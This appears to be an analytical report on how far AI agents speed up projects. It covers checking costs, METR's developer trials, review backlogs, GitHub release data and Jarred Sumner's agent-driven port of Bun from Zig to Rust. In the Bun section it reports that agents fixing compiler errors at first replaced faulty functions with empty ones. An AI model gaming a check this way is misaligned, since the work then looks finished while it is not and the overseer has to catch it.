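Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 90 attempts at once, and each attempt takes 40 minutes and succeeds 30% of the time, as in the first example. If it runs one attempt at a time on each task, it works on 90 tasks at once and finishes about 40 an hour, with an average wait of 133 minutes. If it runs nine attempts at once on each task, it works on only ten tasks at once and finishes about 14 an hour, with an average wait of 42 minutes. The second approach cuts both the average wait and the number of tasks finished per hour by about two-thirds.

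Using more computing power to get a result sooner is worthwhile when other people are waiting for that particular result, but wasteful when there is a long list of equally useful tasks. Under Steinhardt's rule for spreading one chain over more chips, the same speedup would need only 1.8 times the computing power, but delays between ordinary chips prevent gains that large.

Dividing one solution into threads can require much less extra computing power. In ThreadWeaver's timed test, four chips took 142 seconds where one took 162, which shortened the wait by 12% but used 3.5 times as much chip time. However, the extra chips were idle whenever the model was writing a single thread, and a provider with many customers could use them for other work. The model wrote only about 9% more text on AIME 2024, which is probably closer to the extra computing power needed.

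When chips are already full, extra attempts can make everyone wait longer. In the test of 64 chains on one chip, more than half of the time was spent waiting for memory. Providers also charge more when demand is high, and DeepSeek's peak price is about twice its off-peak price. At the peak price, generating three answers with DeepSeek's Flash and choosing one cost $0.176 per mathematics problem, while one answer from Opus cost $0.103 and was more likely to be right. At half the peak price, the Flash method cost $0.088, about 15% less than Opus, but it gave 52 correct answers to Opus's 57.

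## Does a faster task mean a faster project?

An agent can finish a task eight times as fast as a person but speed up the whole project by much less. Someone has to check the agent's work and redo what it got wrong, and most projects include other work that the agent doesn't speed up.

### What failures and checking cost

Suppose an agent attempts a task once, a person checks the result, and the person does the whole task again if the attempt failed. If attempts succeed with probability p, then

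> expected time = AI time + checking time + (1 − p) × human time

GDPval uses the same reasoning to reduce GPT-5's speed ratio from 90 to 1.12. In a simpler example, a task takes a person 8 hours and an agent 1 hour, so the agent alone is 8 times as fast. If checking each attempt takes 45 minutes, and the person has to do the task when the agent fails, which happens half the time, the expected time is 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.75 hours, and the speed ratio is 1.4.

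| Chance of success | Expected time | Speed ratio | Hours the person works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.15 hours | 0.98 | 7.15 |
| 50% | 5.75 hours | 1.4 | 4.75 |
| 80% | 3.35 hours | 2.4 | 2.35 |
| 95% | 2.15 hours | 3.7 | 1.15 |
| 100% | 1.75 hours | 4.6 | 0.75 |

If the agent succeeds less than about 22% of the time, using it takes longer than working without it. As in GDPval, reliability matters more than speed. For an agent with a 50% success rate, infinite speed would raise the ratio from 1.4 to only 1.7, while raising the success rate to 80% at the original speed would raise it to 2.4.

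The formula assumes that the person notices every failure and can't reuse anything from a failed attempt. Missed errors add time later, and reusable work saves some. Tasks like this are also only part of most projects. If they take up half of a project's time and the rest takes as long as before, doing them 2.4 times as fast makes the whole project 1.4 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

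METR has tested how AI affects the time that real software work takes. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large, mature open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers completed 246 tasks of their own choosing, which took about two hours each. AI was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. When it was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded times included work on changes that reviewers requested.

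The developers' tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists and machine-learning experts had forecast cuts of 39% and 38%. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent the rest writing prompts, reviewing the AI's output, waiting for it, or doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Waiting for the model took only 4% of their time, so they would still have been about 14% slower than without AI if the model had responded instantly.

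The developers knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The result is therefore weak evidence about new projects or unfamiliar code. The tools they used are also well out of date now. Automation also slowed workers, by 17.7%, in the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study of computer tasks.

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the original developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

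METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20, which are the tasks with the largest speedups. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

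The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant reports that he held back important or daunting tasks because he might have had to do them without AI. It is uncertain how much this matters. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust the second trial for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions chosen to favour large speedups, and estimated a speedup of about 20%.

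Developers who used agents also had trouble reporting how long a task took, because they often worked on something else while the agent ran. A task might take three hours by the clock but only half an hour of the developer's attention. As agents become more independent, studies will need to record both.

### More code, longer queues for review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the main code. Each active developer opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026.

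The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose too. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase.

AI use probably explains only part of the doubling. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They estimate that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI give increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and took around nine months to double, so a short trial could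 miss most of the gain.

The gain was also about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but in older ones it was only 12% and not statistically significant. This is consistent with the slowdown METR found on mature projects.

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

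Although the company's throughput had risen, the average change took longer to get from the first saved code to the end of review. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took 22% longer than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It doesn't rule out subtler defects or code that is harder to maintain. The company also had unusually good conditions, including unlimited spending on AI tools, so its gains are probably larger than most companies can expect.

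Projects can avoid the queue by reviewing less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, pull requests made by people working with AI closed faster on average than those made by either alone, but most closed without explicit review. How much time this saves in the end depends on how many errors someone has to fix later.

### From code to released software

The gains shrink further between writing code and releasing it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated rise in activity among developers who used autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, or agents that work alone.

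| Measure | Activity relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

If each release contains as much work as before, 30% more releases in the same time means each one takes about 23% less time. Releases may have become larger, in which case the true gain is higher.

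Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human time. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the output of one stage is

> output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

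With an elasticity of 0.25, the exponent is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. Tripling the amount of code while human effort stays the same raises output by 24%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%. That 26% limit would rise if agents also took over reviewing and releasing, as they have begun to do.

Releasing more software hasn't yet led people to use more of it. Demirer and colleagues studied four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had risen on most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study covers mainly public code and excludes software that companies write for internal use, where the pattern could differ.

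### Working at night and supervising several agents

The expected-time formula counts the agent's hour as waiting time, but a person can do something else during it, or sleep. Suppose someone gives agents ten of the 8-hour tasks in the evening and has the finished attempts by morning. Checking them takes 7.5 hours. If eight are right, redoing the other two takes 16 hours. The ten tasks then take about three working days instead of ten, a speedup of 3.4, compared with 2.4 for someone who waits for each agent. At a 50% success rate, the speedup is only 1.7 because the person has to redo five tasks.

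In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes how people decide what needs doing and several agents each take on a limited part of it. Dividing the work this way works best if the tasks don't depend on each other and the agents need no help.

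Answering an agent's question may take someone only a minute, but the agent can wait hours for the answer. If an agent starts a six-hour job at 6 p.m. and has a question at 8 p.m., it may not get an answer until 9 a.m., so the job finishes at 1 p.m. and takes 19 hours instead of 6. Running several agents at once keeps the person busy but doesn't remove this delay. Running several also makes the amount of agent work a poor measure of progress. As eWeek points out, OpenAI's count of agent workdays measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

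### How one engineer ported Bun in 11 days

Some large projects have nevertheless taken much less time. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript and building software with it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how he used AI agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He wanted to switch because Bun kept leaking memory and crashing, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems.

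Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year for the job. One engineer using about 50 automated workflows finished it in 11 days, from 3 to 14 May 2026. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, mostly a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is describing his employer's product.

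He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. Another workflow determined how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He then tested the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

The first full run went wrong within about two minutes because the agents used version-control commands that disrupted each other's work. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents among four separate copies of the code. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the writing stage took about two days, but none of the code worked yet.

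Next, the agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors in around 12 hours. At first they replaced some of the faulty functions with empty ones, so Sumner had to change their instructions. They then got the program to start and worked through its tests. On the first full run on the company's test machines, 972 test files failed. Two days later, only 23 did. Writing the code took less than a fifth of the 11 days, and most of the rest went on making it work.

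The agents worked through the night, making 798 commits between 1 and 4 a.m. on 6 May. Running many at once was also essential, because they wrote 690 million tokens, which would take a single agent about 100 days at 80 tokens a second. But Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows, reading their output and correcting the instructions.

He gives much of the credit to Bun's test suite, which makes over a million checks and is written in TypeScript, so it worked on the new version without translation. The agents also had the old program to copy, and Sumner asked them to translate it closely without redesigning anything. Few projects start with such a complete description of what the finished program has to do. For each piece of code, one Claude wrote it and at least two others looked for faults, seeing only the changes and not the writer's reasoning. When the agents kept making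 the same mistake, he changed the workflow instead of fixing the code by hand.

The port passed every test but still introduced defects. By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19, all since fixed. One lowered the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached the limit. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Prisma, a database company, put it into production before the stable release, and according to Sumner it passed tests that the old version had failed. Bun 1.4.1, announced on 4 September (jarred, 2026, *Bun v1.4.1*), fixed 202 issues. It is unclear how many of these, if any, came from the port.

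The speedup also depends on when the project counts as finished. The table divides Sumner's estimate of a year by the time the port took to reach three points. Anthropic began using the Rust version in its own Claude Code in June, and Willison confirmed this in July by finding Rust file names inside the program. The stable release followed in August, as jarred, ciro and colleagues (2026) announced in *Bun 1.4*.

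| Point reached | Days from the start | One year ÷ time taken |
|---|---|---|
| All tests passed and the code merged, 14 May | 11 | 33 |
| In use in Claude Code, 17 June | 45 | 8 |
| Stable release, 20 August | 109 | 3.3 |

The last figure is too low, because a port written by people would also have needed time between merging and release, and Bun 1.4 included other new features. If the human team had needed the same 98 days after merging, it would have taken 463 days in total, and the ratio would be about 4.2. All of these ratios depend on Sumner's guess that the team would have needed a year to write the port. He says they would never have spent that long on it, so without the agents it probably wouldn't have happened.
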